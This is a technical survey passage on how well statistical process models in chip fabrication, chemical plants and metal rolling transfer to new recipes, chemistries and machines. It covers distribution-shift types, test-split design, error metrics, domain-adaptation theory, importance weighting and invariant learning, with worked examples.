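# How far learned process models transfer across recipes, chemistries and equipment

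## What a learned process model predicts and what changes in a new setting

A learned process model is a statistical model, fitted to data, that predicts the outcome of a physical process, such as the etch depth in a silicon wafer, the yield of a reaction in a flask, or the number of charging cycles before a battery cell wears out. Engineers use such models where the real measurement is slow or expensive. The models tend to work on new items made the same way on the same machine, but they often get worse when the recipe, the chemistry or the machine changes. Whether one model can serve a whole factory depends on how much worse it gets and whether anyone can know that beforehand.

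A recipe lists the control values for one process, such as temperatures, pressures, gas flows, powers and times. Chemistry means the substances involved and the reactions between them. Equipment means the machine; chip makers call one machine a tool and the vessels inside it chambers. A setting is one combination of recipe, chemistry and equipment, which machine-learning papers call a domain. Engineers fit a model on one or more source settings and use it in a target setting. A run is one batch of items that a machine processes together or in one sequence.

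### What goes in and what comes out

Chip factories use learned models for virtual metrology, which means predicting a wafer measurement from machine data instead of taking it. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses two production datasets from an etch process, with 899 and 5,798 wafers. For each wafer the inputs are the identifiers of the tool, chamber, lot and slot, the time series from the machine's sensors, and the spectrum of light given off during the etch. The output is one number, the critical dimension, which is the size of the etched features.

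In a chemical plant, the same idea is called a soft sensor. Chen, Li and Zio (2026), in *Causal Feature Selection Framework for Stable Soft Sensor Modeling*, use the standard example of a debutanizer column, a distillation tower in an oil refinery. Operators want as little butane as possible in the product at the bottom, but gas chromatography measures the butane content too slowly for them to react. The soft sensor estimates the content from four temperatures, one pressure and two flows. It also uses readings from up to 100 time steps back, because a change at the top of the column takes time to reach the bottom.

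A surrogate is a model that approximates a slower numerical simulation. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) trains surrogates on 5,000 simulations of hot rolling, in which rollers squeeze a metal slab into a sheet. The inputs are the slab's thickness, its core and surface temperatures, and the geometry of the gap between the rolls. The output is a whole field, with values such as plastic strain at each of roughly 500 points in the metal.

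Unlike the other two, the surrogate can receive every cause of its outcome as an input, which matters for transfer. A simulation's result depends only on the parameters someone entered, whereas a real etch chamber has a history, worn parts and sensors with small errors, most of which the data file doesn't record.

### Why factories want one model for many settings

Fitting a new model wherever an existing one fails is hard because there are so many settings to cover. Chip production can involve hundreds or thousands of process steps, each with its own recipe, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *When And Where To Implement AI/ML In Fabs*, and several chambers may perform the same step. Gentner, Kyek and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Scalability of Virtual Metrology*, called a separate model for every chamber in a factory unsustainable. Chip makers try to make chambers alike, which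 they call matching, but product mix, process history and the state of the equipment make this difficult. Gentner and colleagues studied two chambers of identical design whose data still followed different distributions.

Each model also needs measured outcomes to learn from, which are scarce. Li, Hsieh and Cheng (2026), in *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?*, collected data for six production conditions. In the smallest set, 241 wafers had a quality measurement, while the sensors supplied 13,794 readings per wafer. *Improving Virtual Metrology Predictions via Parameter-Based Transfer Learning and Active Learning*, a study on wafer data from the disk-drive maker Seagate, describes a more severe shortage in plants that make many products in small amounts, where recipes and tools change often, each new product starts with almost no measurements, and retraining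 for every setting is not feasible. Curreri, Patanè and Xibilia (2021), in *RNN- and LSTM-Based Soft Sensors Transferability for an Industrial Process*, point out that each soft sensor also takes labour, because someone has to choose the inputs, the type and order of model, and its tuning parameters.

Oil drilling has the same problem. Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, predict a damaging twisting vibration of the drill string from surface readings. Earlier models for this task assumed constant rock, drill bit and drilling fluid, and a change in any of them required a new model. Yahia and colleagues treat each well as a separate setting and distinguish three cases by the data available from the new well: none, sensor readings without outcomes, or sensor readings with a few outcomes. Each case requires different methods, and results for a model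 given a few outcomes from the new well don't show how a model given none would perform.

### Covariate, conditional and label shift

Write x for everything the model receives and y for the outcome. A setting is then a joint probability distribution over the two, which factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) p(x) = p(x | y) p(y)

The factor p(x) describes which inputs occur, and p(y | x) describes which outcomes follow a given input. Most theory before *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) replaced p(y | x) with a fixed function that gives one outcome per input. A distribution describes a factory better because it allows for measurement noise and unrecorded causes.

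Distribution shift is any difference between the source distribution pₛ and the target distribution pₜ. Its standard kinds differ in which factor stays fixed, and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) sets them out in symbols.

Under covariate shift, pₛ(x) ≠ pₜ(x) but pₛ(y | x) = pₜ(y | x). For example, a plant might run hotter than it used to, while a given temperature still has the same effect.

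Under conditional shift, the same recorded input leads to a different outcome, so pₛ(y | x) ≠ pₜ(y | x). Many papers call this concept shift or concept drift and also require p(x) to stay the same, which a factory with a new product can seldom assume. Conditional shift changes the quantity that the model estimates, which is why *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of software that follows students' progress, describes it as perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to. Li and colleagues report such a case on an etching line that began making a new product under an unchanged recipe. Until then, etch depth had been only loosely related to how long a wafer was processed, but with the new product the two were closely linked. The old model's predictions, which had been off by 10.03 on average, were now off by 44.34.

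Under label shift, pₛ(y) ≠ pₜ(y) while pₛ(x | y) = pₜ(x | y). It arises when people select items by their outcome. Suppose a sensor pattern appears on 80% of faulty wafers and 10% of good ones, and an engineer makes half the training set faulty wafers to give the model enough examples of faults. In that set, a wafer with the pattern is faulty with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.05), or 89%. On a production line where 2% of wafers are faulty, the probability is 0.016/(0.016 + 0.098), or 14%. The physics is the same in both places, but the model will greatly overestimate the probability of a fault on the production line unless someone corrects for the base rate.

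The literature on factories uses the terms "covariate shift" and "label shift" loosely. Choi and colleagues call drift in sensor levels covariate shift and drift in the measured dimensions label shift, without establishing that the other factor of the joint distribution stayed fixed. They had good reason to report both drifts, but the drifts alone do not show whether p(y | x) stayed the same. This matters because, according to *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026), no meaningful prediction in the target is possible without some assumption about the nature of the shift. The paper also notes the criticism that neither covariate shift nor label shift alone covers the usual cases.

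Covariate shift is mild when the target's inputs stay inside the source's support, the region of input space in which the source distribution can produce data. The model then interpolates, and although it may have few examples nearby, more source data would supply them. The shift is severe when the inputs leave the support, because two models can agree everywhere inside it and disagree outside, and no amount of source data can show which is right. With many inputs, it is easy to leave the support without noticing. For example, a factory that has always run its hot recipes briefly and its cool ones for a long time has no data on long, hot recipes, even though the temperature and duration are each within their usual ranges.

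### A worked example

The Arrhenius law gives the rate of many chemical reactions at an absolute temperature T as k = A exp(−E/RT). E is the activation energy, the barrier that molecules must cross to react, R is the gas constant (8.314 joules per mole and kelvin), and A is a constant of the reaction. Relative to the rate at 350 K, A drops out:

k(T)/k(350) = exp[(E/R)(1/350 − 1/T)]

Suppose E = 50 kJ/mol and an engineer fits a straight line by least squares to the rates from runs at 350, 360 and 370 K. The table lists the line's predictions beside the true relative rates for the original process and two altered ones.

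| Thermometer reading | Original process | Straight line | Second chamber, thermometer 5 K low | New chemistry, 70 kJ/mol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 K | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.27 | 1.00 |
| 360 K | 1.61 | 1.71 | 2.03 | 1.95 |
| 370 K | 2.53 | 2.48 | 3.14 | 3.67 |
| 420 K | 17.5 | 6.3 | 20.7 | 55.1 |

Changing the recipe to 420 K is pure covariate shift because the chamber and reaction stay the same and only the input changes, moving outside the support of the training data. The fitted line was accurate to about 4% at 365 K, a temperature without a run, but at 420 K it predicts 6.3 when the true value is 17.5. More runs between 350 and 370 K would not fix this. Fitting the logarithm of the rate against 1/T recovers 17.5 exactly from the same three runs, but this works only if the same rate law holds at 420 K. If a second reaction took over at 400 K, the three runs would contain no evidence of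 it.

Now the engineer moves the process to a second chamber whose thermometer reads 5 K low. When it reads 360 K, the chamber is at 365 K and the reaction runs about 26% faster. The recorded inputs are the same but the rate differs, so this is conditional shift, and both the straight line and the correct Arrhenius formula give wrong predictions. Pooling equal amounts of data from both chambers without recording which is which gives a prediction of 1.82 at that reading, 13% too high for the first chamber and 10% too low for the second. A single measurement in the second chamber would show that the reaction runs faster than predicted, but not why. Multiplying every prediction by 1.26 corrects the one at a reading of 360 K but gives too high a value at 420 K, where the true ratio is 1.18.

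If a new chemistry has an activation energy of 70 kJ/mol and the same rate as the old one at 350 K, then at 370 K it runs at 3.67 times that rate, compared with 2.53 times for the old chemistry. This is also conditional shift, and it is easy to miss because the old formula is still exactly right at 350 K, so an engineer who checks only that temperature won't see the error.

The kind of shift depends partly on which variables are recorded. If the data include the true temperature, p(y | x) no longer differs between chambers. If activation energy is an input, the new chemistry becomes a covariate shift, but it lies outside the support of the source data, which contain only the value 50 and so provide no evidence about what happens at 70.

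### Random, held-out-group and chronological tests

Researchers estimate a model's error on data held out from training, and how they choose those data determines which changes in recipe, chemistry or equipment the estimate can reflect.

A random test draws its items at random from the whole dataset. When items come in runs, almost every test item then has companions from its own run in the training data. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (Amirabgir, Ferrario and colleagues, 2026) describes a facility where a typical furnace run holds 25 wafers. If each wafer goes into the test set with probability 0.2, a test wafer has no companion in the training data only when the other 24 are also in the test set. The probability of that is 0.2²⁴, or about 2 in 10¹⁷. Even with runs of three wafers, 96% of test wafers have a companion in the training data.

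Training wafers from the same run as a test wafer help to predict it because wafers from one run share whatever was peculiar to that run. Amirabgir and colleagues found that roughly half the variance in the gain of their devices lay between runs. If the variance is 1 between runs and 1 within them, a model can appear to explain almost half of the total just by identifying a wafer's run, from a date or a sensor's resting level, and predicting the average of 20 training wafers from that run. Its squared error on test wafers from those runs averages 1.05, against a total variance of 2, but it explains none of the variance for wafers from a new run.

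*How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?* (2026), on radio recordings of drones, draws the same distinction between fit within a recording and generalisation across recordings. Repeating the random split more times does not help measure generalisation, since it only makes the estimate of fit within a recording more stable. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, state that the held-out unit must match whatever will be new in use. In their example, 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as 30 independent units for any statement about a new person.

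A held-out-group test follows that rule by keeping a whole recipe, chemistry, machine or run out of the training data. The choice of group determines what the test measures. Li and colleagues hold out whole lots within each production condition, which tests the model on new lots in familiar conditions but not on a new chamber. Larger groups also leave fewer test cases. A company with four chambers has only four, however many wafers it measured. Engineers must also scale inputs and choose models without using the held-out group, or information about it leaks into the training.

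A chronological test trains on earlier items and tests on later ones. Choi and colleagues train on the first 25% of their wafers and keep the last 60% for a final blind test. This resembles real use, but Li and colleagues observe that a poor score could mean either that the model never captured the relation between sensors and quality, or that it did and the process then drifted. They therefore did not order their lots by time, and they accept that their results may overestimate accuracy on later lots. A later date also doesn't guarantee a new setting, since next month's wafers may come from the same chamber under the same recipe.

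Random folds can still be a valid test of interpolation in some cases, as *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges. A factory relies on interpolation when it measures a few wafers from every run and predicts the rest. The random test is the wrong one for a new recipe or tool, and chemical and factory data show how far its scores can differ from scores on held-out groups.

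### Reading R² and nRMSE

The most common score for such tests is R², the share of variance that a model explains on the test data:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is a measured outcome, ŷᵢ its prediction and ȳ the mean of the measured outcomes in the test set. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts ȳ scores 0. A model that scores below 0 does worse than that constant, which is common under shift. In one of Choi and colleagues' blind tests, a linear model without updates scored −0.60. A model with a negative R² can still rank recipes usefully. The straight line in the Arrhenius example has an R² of 0.99 on the three temperatures it was fitted to and −5.4 at 410, 420 and 430 K, but it still puts those three in the right order.

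R² also depends on how widely the outcomes vary. A model with a typical error of 1 nanometre has an R² of 0.96 on pooled recipes whose outcomes have a standard deviation of 5 nanometres, and 0.31 within a single recipe where the standard deviation is 1.2 nanometres. The error is the same in both cases, although the lower R² could be mistaken for a failure of transfer.

The root mean squared error, RMSE = √[Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²/n] for n test items, is in the units of the outcome, so it cannot be used to compare an error in temperature with an error in strain. The normalised version, nRMSE, is the same quantity calculated after scaling the outputs, and Setinek and colleagues average it over all the fields that a simulation produces. Papers choose different scales. If the scale is the standard deviation of the test outcomes, then R² = 1 − nRMSE² and the two scores carry the same information. If the scale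 comes from the source data, it stays the same in every target setting, which makes nRMSE safer for comparing errors before and after a shift.

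## What theory can and cannot guarantee for a new setting

An engineer can calculate R² or nRMSE for a new setting only after measuring outcomes there. Learning theory covers the situation before then, when the engineer has measured wafers from one chamber but only sensor readings from another, the target. It provides conditions under which the error in the target has to be small, and a proof that without such conditions no method can guarantee anything. Most of the theorems concern classification, so an outcome here is usually 0 or 1 (a wafer fails or passes inspection, for example), and a model's error is the share of items it classifies wrongly.

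### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the inequality on which much later work builds. It applies to a fixed family of candidate models, such as all linear classifiers. For every model h in the family,

εₜ(h) ≤ εₛ(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here εₜ(h) is the model's error in the target and εₛ(h) its error in the source. The divergence d(S, T) measures how differently the two settings distribute their inputs. Any two models h and h′ from the family disagree on some share of the items in each setting, and the divergence comes from the pair for which that share differs most:

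d(S, T) = 2 max |Prₛ[h(x) ≠ h′(x)] − Prₜ[h(x) ≠ h′(x)]|

The joint error λ is the smallest value of εₛ(h) + εₜ(h) that any single model in the family achieves. It is small if one model works well in both settings.

To prove the bound, let h* be the best joint model. Whenever h is wrong about a target item, either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree, so εₜ(h) is at most εₜ(h*) plus their rate of disagreement in the target. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement in the source by at most half the divergence. In the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most εₛ(h) + εₛ(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since εₛ(h*) + εₜ(h*) = λ.

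A divergence defined for a particular family of models ignores differences between settings that cannot affect those models. For example, if every model classifies wafers by a threshold on one temperature, two models give different predictions only for wafers between their thresholds, so only the share of wafers in each temperature interval matters. A distance that compares the probabilities of all possible events is stricter than necessary, and nobody could estimate it accurately from a finite sample.

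Most process models predict numbers rather than classes. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) extended the theory to general measures of error. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) states this version of the bound for bounded error measures that obey the triangle inequality. Absolute error qualifies if the outcomes lie in a limited range, but squared error does not. The bound again combines a source error, a divergence between inputs and a term for how well one model could serve both settings.

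### Estimating the terms

Held-out source data give the source error. The divergence needs no outcomes at all, because an engineer can estimate it by training a classifier to separate the two settings. The procedure is to mark each source item 0 and each target item 1, train the classifier on equal numbers of both, and find its error e. The estimate is

d̂ = 2(1 − 2e)

In machine learning, this is called the proxy A-distance. It is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (e = 0.5) and 2 when it separates the settings perfectly. An error of 10% gives a distance of 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the bound.

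Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in this estimate. The theorem requires an upper bound on the divergence, but the estimate gives a lower bound, because a trained classifier may not be the best one possible and because it separates items with one model, while the definition uses disagreements between two. Computing the exact divergence is intractable even for linear classifiers. The estimate also depends on the type of classifier. Redko and colleagues give an example of mixed source and target samples that a linear classifier fails to separate but a nonlinear one separates fairly well.

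Finite samples add another term to the bound, 4√[(2v ln 2m + ln(2/δ))/m], where m is the number of unlabelled items from each setting and δ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. The VC dimension v measures how flexible the model family is. It is the size of the largest set of items that the family's models can classify in every possible way. For linear classifiers it is one more than the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, 10,000 wafers from each chamber and δ = 0.05, the extra term is 0.82. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so this term alone makes the bound almost worthless. With a million wafers from each chamber, the term falls to 0.10.

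In a factory, a single sensor can also make the bound useless, even if that sensor has nothing to do with the outcome. If it always reads slightly higher in the second chamber than it ever does in the first, a classifier can separate the chambers perfectly from that sensor alone, and the proxy A-distance is then 2.

Nobody can estimate the joint error λ from unlabelled data alone, because it includes an error on the target. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out that anyone with enough measured target items to estimate λ accurately would not need to transfer a model. In their own experiment, they assumed λ was negligible. Redko and colleagues find that most of the bounds they survey contain a similar term, which also requires target outcomes to estimate.

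### Two chambers with identical inputs

Suppose a sensor reading x is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both of two chambers. In chamber A the outcome is y = x, and in chamber B it is y = 1 − x. Only four models are possible:

| Model | Error in chamber A | Error in chamber B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Always predict 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Predict x | 0 | 1 | 1 |
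| Predict 1 − x | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The inputs have the same distribution in both chambers, so the divergence is zero and no classifier could separate one chamber's inputs from the other's. A model fitted in chamber A has no errors there but is wrong about every wafer in chamber B. The bound still holds because λ is 1, but its two measurable terms, the error in chamber A and the divergence, are both zero, so measuring them would not reveal the failure.

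Recording each wafer's chamber doesn't help while all the measured outcomes come from chamber A. If the engineer knew that these were the only two possibilities, one measured wafer from chamber B would show which one is true. The example is extreme, but production data do contain an effect that reverses sign between runs.

### The impossibility theorems

The two chambers differ by a conditional shift. Such failures can also occur under covariate shift, where the same input has the same outcome everywhere. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*. They considered every method that receives labelled source items and unlabelled target items, in any finite numbers, and asked which assumptions guarantee a good model.

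One theorem shows that covariate shift and a small divergence do not guarantee successful transfer without a small joint error. Suppose the source chamber has run only at odd numbers of degrees and the target chamber only at even ones, over the same range, and that every source wafer failed but every target wafer will pass. For models that are thresholds on temperature, the divergence is close to zero because every temperature interval contains nearly the same share of wafers from each chamber. Covariate shift also holds, since no temperature occurs in both chambers and so none has two different outcomes. But the source data are equally compatible with every target wafer failing. Whatever a method predicts, its error rates in these two cases add up to 1, so it is wrong about at least half the target wafers in one of them.

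Their other theorem keeps the assumptions of covariate shift and a small joint error λ but allows a large divergence, with the target in a region where the source has hardly any data. Suppose 99% of source wafers ran below 370 K and all target wafers will run above it. Some model may well be accurate on both groups, because errors on the hotter source wafers add at most 1 percentage point to its source error. A small λ means only that such a model exists, and the source data may still not show whether it predicts passes or failures above 370 K.

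A small divergence and a small joint error are together enough for transfer, even if the method simply fits the source data. The covariate shift assumption is then unnecessary, and it cannot replace either of the other two.

Someone could object that these constructions depend on inputs that never occur in both settings. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, removed that escape. They assumed covariate shift, zero divergence and a weight ratio of at least one half, which means that the source produces every possible target input at least half as often as the target does. They even assumed that one of two constant models, "always pass" or "always fail", is perfect in the target. A single measured target wafer would show which. Without one, a method that is to have an error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ needs a total number of labelled source items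 and unlabelled target items of at least

√[(1 − 2(ε + δ)) N]

where N is the number of distinct inputs that can occur. A case that satisfies their assumptions shows why. Let the source produce all N inputs equally often, with half of them passing and half failing, and let the target contain either only the passing inputs or only the failing ones. If the inputs have no structure, the only way to find out which is to come across a target wafer with exactly the same input as a measured source wafer. As with shared birthdays, such matches become likely once the samples approach the square root of N. For ε = δ = 0.1, six recipe settings with ten levels each require 775 items, ten settings require about 77,000, and twenty require 7.7 billion.

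In real processes, a slightly hotter recipe usually gives only a slightly different result. Redko and colleagues report that limiting how steeply the outcome can change replaces N in the formula with (L + 1)ᵏ, where k is the number of inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and L is the largest change in the outcome per unit of input. If the outcome can go from 0 to 1 over a quarter of an input's range, L is 4, and the minimum is about 2,400 items for ten inputs and 7.6 million for twenty.

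Smoothness also makes a guarantee possible for the nearest-neighbour method, which gives each target item the outcome of the most similar source item (Ben-David, 2012, *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*). The guarantee requires covariate shift, a weight ratio above zero, and an outcome that rarely changes abruptly where there are many items. Under these conditions, the excess error shrinks as source data accumulate, even without any target data. The part of the bound that depends on the number n of source items is proportional to n^(−1/(k+1)), where k is the number of measurements. For the debutanizer's seven measurements, halving this part takes 256 times as much source data, and including readings from earlier time steps would increase that factor.

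Worst-case theorems like these establish that every method fails on some relation between inputs and outcomes. That relation may be one that few factories have, such as a process that alternates between success and failure with each degree, so the theorems do not predict how a typical model will perform. The upper bounds are also poor numerical forecasts. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues tested theirs on classifying Amazon reviews of five kinds of product as positive or negative. The estimated distance from books or DVDs to clothing was by itself well above one half, which made the bound useless for a two-way choice. However, more distant product types did give higher errors in the target, so the estimate helped show which source to prefer. It worked there partly because words of praise are much the same for all products, which kept λ small.

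Recent theory has not removed the need for assumptions about the shift, as *Factorizable joint shift revisited* confirms.

### Importance weighting and its cost

If covariate shift does hold and the source covers the target, there is a classical correction. Each source item receives the weight

w(x) = pₜ(x)/pₛ(x)

so that inputs which are more common in the target count for more. The weighted average error over source items then estimates the error in the target, and an engineer can fit a model by minimising it. This matters most when no model in the family is exactly right. A straight line fitted to a curved relation will be accurate wherever the data are dense, and the weights move that region towards the target.

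Weighting the source items increases variance, because a few items can have most of the total weight. A standard measure of this effect is the effective sample size, which for n source items is about n/E[w²], with the expectation taken over the source. Suppose the only input is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 in both settings, with mean 0 in the source and m in the target. Dividing the target density by the source density gives w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2). Over the source, w has mean 1 and E[w²] = exp(m²), so n source items are equivalent to about n exp(−m²) items from the target.

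| Shift in standard deviations | Value of 10,000 source wafers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,788 |
| 1 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 183 |
| 3 | 1.2 |

With several independent inputs, m² is the sum of their squared shifts. Nine inputs that each shift by one standard deviation therefore have the same effect as one input that shifts by three, and so do 36 inputs that each shift by half a standard deviation. An engineer would probably not be alarmed by any one of these smaller shifts, but either set of them reduces the effective sample size from 10,000 wafers to about one.

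The loss is also easy to underestimate. At m = 3, the wafers that contribute most to E[w²] have inputs near 6, and a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none, so an engineer who calculates the effective sample size from the observed weights will typically get a few dozen. In practice the weights are also unknown, and Ben-David notes that learning the density ratio at each point may take an unrealistically large sample from the target.

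Weighting can make a good model worse. In one pair of examples from Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and target inputs fall only in the top tenth of that range. Source items fail between 0.7 and 0.9 and pass everywhere else. The allowed models predict a pass below some threshold and a failure above it. The best threshold for the source is 0.7, which gets only the top tenth wrong. If target items pass, as covariate shift implies, the unweighted model is wrong about all of them, and weighting removes the error by moving the threshold to 1. If target items fail, the unweighted model is right about all of them and the weighted model is wrong about all of them. The labelled source data and unlabelled target data are the same in both cases, so it is impossible to tell from them whether weighting will help.

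### When the supports do not overlap

Importance weighting is impossible where the source has no data, because the ratio pₜ(x)/pₛ(x) has a zero in the denominator. In the Arrhenius example from the previous section, the training runs lay between 350 and 370 K and the new recipe ran at 420 K. Every training run gets a weight of zero because the new recipe never runs at those temperatures.

Extending a guarantee from the source to the target requires an assumption about the relation itself, such as a limit on how steeply the outcome can change. In the example, the steepest slope within the training range is 0.11 per kelvin, at 370 K, where the relative rate is 2.53. If the slope never exceeded that, the rate at 420 K would be at most 8.1. The true rate is 17.5, because the slope has grown to 0.60 at 420 K. A limit that holds throughout the source can therefore fail in the target.

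A source distribution can be close to the target distribution without covering it. In *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) construct one case in which the source covers the target completely and another in which a substantial part of the target lies outside the source. The maximum mean discrepancy, a common measure of distance between distributions, is smaller in the second case, although only the first allows reliable estimation. They propose measuring how much more probability the target has than the source in regions where the source density is low. This measure is 0 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. A new recipe confined to a narrow part of a factory's old operating range can therefore be far from the old data by a distance measure and still allow reliable estimation, provided that covariate shift holds.

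Many neural networks are built from ReLU units, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network consists of finitely many linear pieces, so along any straight line away from the data it eventually enters its last piece and is linear from there on. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that trained networks quickly approach linear functions outside the training range. A network that matched the Arrhenius curve perfectly up to 370 K and then continued at its final slope would predict 8.1 at 420 K, less than half the true rate.

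Xu, Zhang and colleagues also proved that networks of this kind can extrapolate correctly when the true relation is linear and the training data cover enough directions. Fitting the logarithm of the rate against 1/T succeeded in the Arrhenius example because that relation is linear. The choice of inputs and outputs can therefore matter more than the size of the network.

### Features that look alike in source and target

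The Ben-David bound suggests another strategy. If a large divergence is the problem, one could transform the inputs until the source and the target look the same. A function φ turns each input into features, and a predictor f works only on those features. Training minimises

source error of f(φ(x)) + α × distance between the source and target distributions of φ(x)

where α sets the balance between the two goals. In the adversarial version, a second network learns to separate source features from target features, while training adjusts φ to make that separation fail. None of this needs measured outcomes from the target, which explains its appeal for factories with plenty of sensor data and few measurements.

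Unlabelled data do not show whether a chamber runs cooler or its thermometer reads low, so subtracting each chamber's average temperature reading can either correct an error or remove a real difference. Suppose a source chamber runs at 350, 360 and 370 K, and a second chamber's thermometer reads 345, 355 and 365 K. If the second chamber runs at the same true temperatures as the first and its thermometer reads 5 K low, the subtraction makes the features identical and corrects the thermometer exactly. If the thermometer is accurate and the chamber runs 5 K cooler, the subtraction removes a real difference. At 355 K the model then predicts the rate for 360 K, which is 26% too high.

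Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a case in which alignment eliminates a good solution. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, with outcome 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, with outcome 1 below 1.5. A model that predicts 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is perfect in both settings. Adding 1 to each source input and subtracting 1 from each target input makes both sets of features uniform between 0 and 1, so they match perfectly. However, outcome 1 now belongs to the upper half of the features in the source and to the lower half in the target, so every model's errors in the two settings add up to 1, as for the two chambers. The transformation reduces the divergence to zero but raises λ from 0 to 1.

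Alignment also conflicts with any difference in outcome rates between the two settings. If the features have identical distributions, a model must predict the same failure rate in both settings. If 2% of source wafers and 50% of target wafers fail, the model's error rates in the two settings must add up to at least 48%. Zhao and colleagues proved a more general lower bound that also covers features that match only in part. Their bound is weaker when the match is perfect, giving 12.8% in this example.

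They also trained an adversarial network on three collections of digit images that differ in how often each digit occurs. Accuracy on the target rose rapidly in fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source kept improving. Alignment therefore helped at first, which the lower bound alone would not have suggested. But someone without target outcomes would not know when to stop training.

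The alignment objective can also have several perfect solutions that behave very differently in the target. In an example adapted from Johansson and colleagues, the factory again runs its hot recipes briefly and its cool ones for a long time, and only the long runs pass. A new product reverses the pattern, with long hot runs and short cool ones, but duration alone still determines whether a run passes. Temperature and duration, each taken alone, have the same distribution in both settings and predict the source outcomes perfectly, so a model that uses either one fully satisfies the training objective. On the new product, a model that uses duration makes no errors, while one that uses temperature is always wrong. Covariate shift holds for the two inputs together but fails for temperature alone, because the transformation dropped duration. Johansson and colleagues show that covariate shift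 is guaranteed to survive a transformation only if the transformation is invertible, meaning that it loses no information.

### Learning from several source settings

The temperature rule would have been easy to reject with data from another factory where long recipes were sometimes hot. Several source settings can supply information that a single one lacks, but the result depends on how their models are combined. Suppose one chamber runs only recipe A, whose wafers always pass, and another runs only recipe B, whose wafers always fail. Each chamber's model makes the same prediction every time and is perfect in that chamber. In a third chamber that runs both recipes equally often, any fixed average of the two models has a mean absolute error of one half. Redko and colleagues describe a better combination, which weights each model by how likely its own setting was to produce the input in question.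 If the target's inputs are a mixture of the sources' inputs and the relation between input and outcome is unchanged, this combination's error in the target is no larger than the largest error any of the models has in its own source.

Invariant prediction is meant for targets outside such mixtures. It looks for features φ(x) for which the same predictor is best in every source setting. This requires the relation between φ(x) and the outcome to be the same across settings, rather than the distribution of φ(x), as in feature alignment. The hope is that a relation that holds in many settings reflects the physics and will hold in the next one, while relations that depend on a particular chamber will vary and so be excluded. Invariant risk minimisation is a well-known training objective for this.

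Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2021), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, examined how many settings this takes. In their model, some inputs have a stable relation to the outcome and others have one that changes between settings. For linear features, the number of training settings must exceed the number of independent dimensions in which the unstable inputs vary. Otherwise, a combination of unstable inputs can look perfectly invariant.

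Suppose the outcome y is +1 or −1, and two unstable sensors have average readings of y and 3y in one chamber and 3y and y in another, with the same amount of noise. The sum of the two sensors averages 4y in both chambers, so its relation to the outcome appears stable. In a third chamber, where the averages are −y and −y, the sum averages −2y, and a model that relies on it gets most predictions wrong. If the third chamber is included in training, no combination of the two sensors keeps a constant, useful relation to y, so three chambers are needed to rule out false stability in two unstable dimensions.

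By this count, a factory with four chambers can rule out at most three unstable dimensions, however many wafers it measures. One of the etching datasets from the previous section has 13,794 sensor readings per wafer. Many of these are correlated, so there are far fewer independent dimensions, but there is little reason to expect three or fewer. For nonlinear features, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski showed that a model can almost satisfy the objective in training and still behave like an ordinary fitted model in a target setting that is different enough.

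### How a few target outcomes change the limits

The impossibility theorems apply only while no target outcomes have been measured. Once some have, an engineer can fit a model by minimising a weighted sum of its errors, with weight α on the target items and 1 − α on the source items. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues derived the α that minimises their bound. It depends on the sizes of both samples, the VC dimension v and a total discrepancy A, which is half the divergence plus λ and a sampling term. Once the number of measured target items reaches v/A², the best α is 1, which means discarding the source data, because even an infinite amount of it would only do harm. For values close to those in their review experiment, v = 1,601 and A = 0.715, this happens at about 3,130 target items.

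For a linear classifier with 20 inputs, the same formula gives 525 target wafers if A is 0.2 and 8,400 if A is 0.05. These figures are rough because they come from minimising a bound and A includes the unknown λ, but they show that how long old data stay useful depends strongly on how similar the settings are.

Another approach measures the value of source data with an exponent ρ, which is 1 when the settings are identical and grows as the source becomes less informative about the target. If the best source model is also the best target model, n source items are worth roughly v(n/v)^(1/ρ) target items. For v = 10 and 10,000 source wafers, that is 10,000 target wafers at ρ = 1, 316 at ρ = 2 and 100 at ρ = 3. At ρ = 3, ten times as much source data would raise the value only from 100 to about 215, so measuring another 115 wafers in the new chamber would help about as much as measuring 90,000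 more in the old one.

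## Simulation studies in which the shift is controlled

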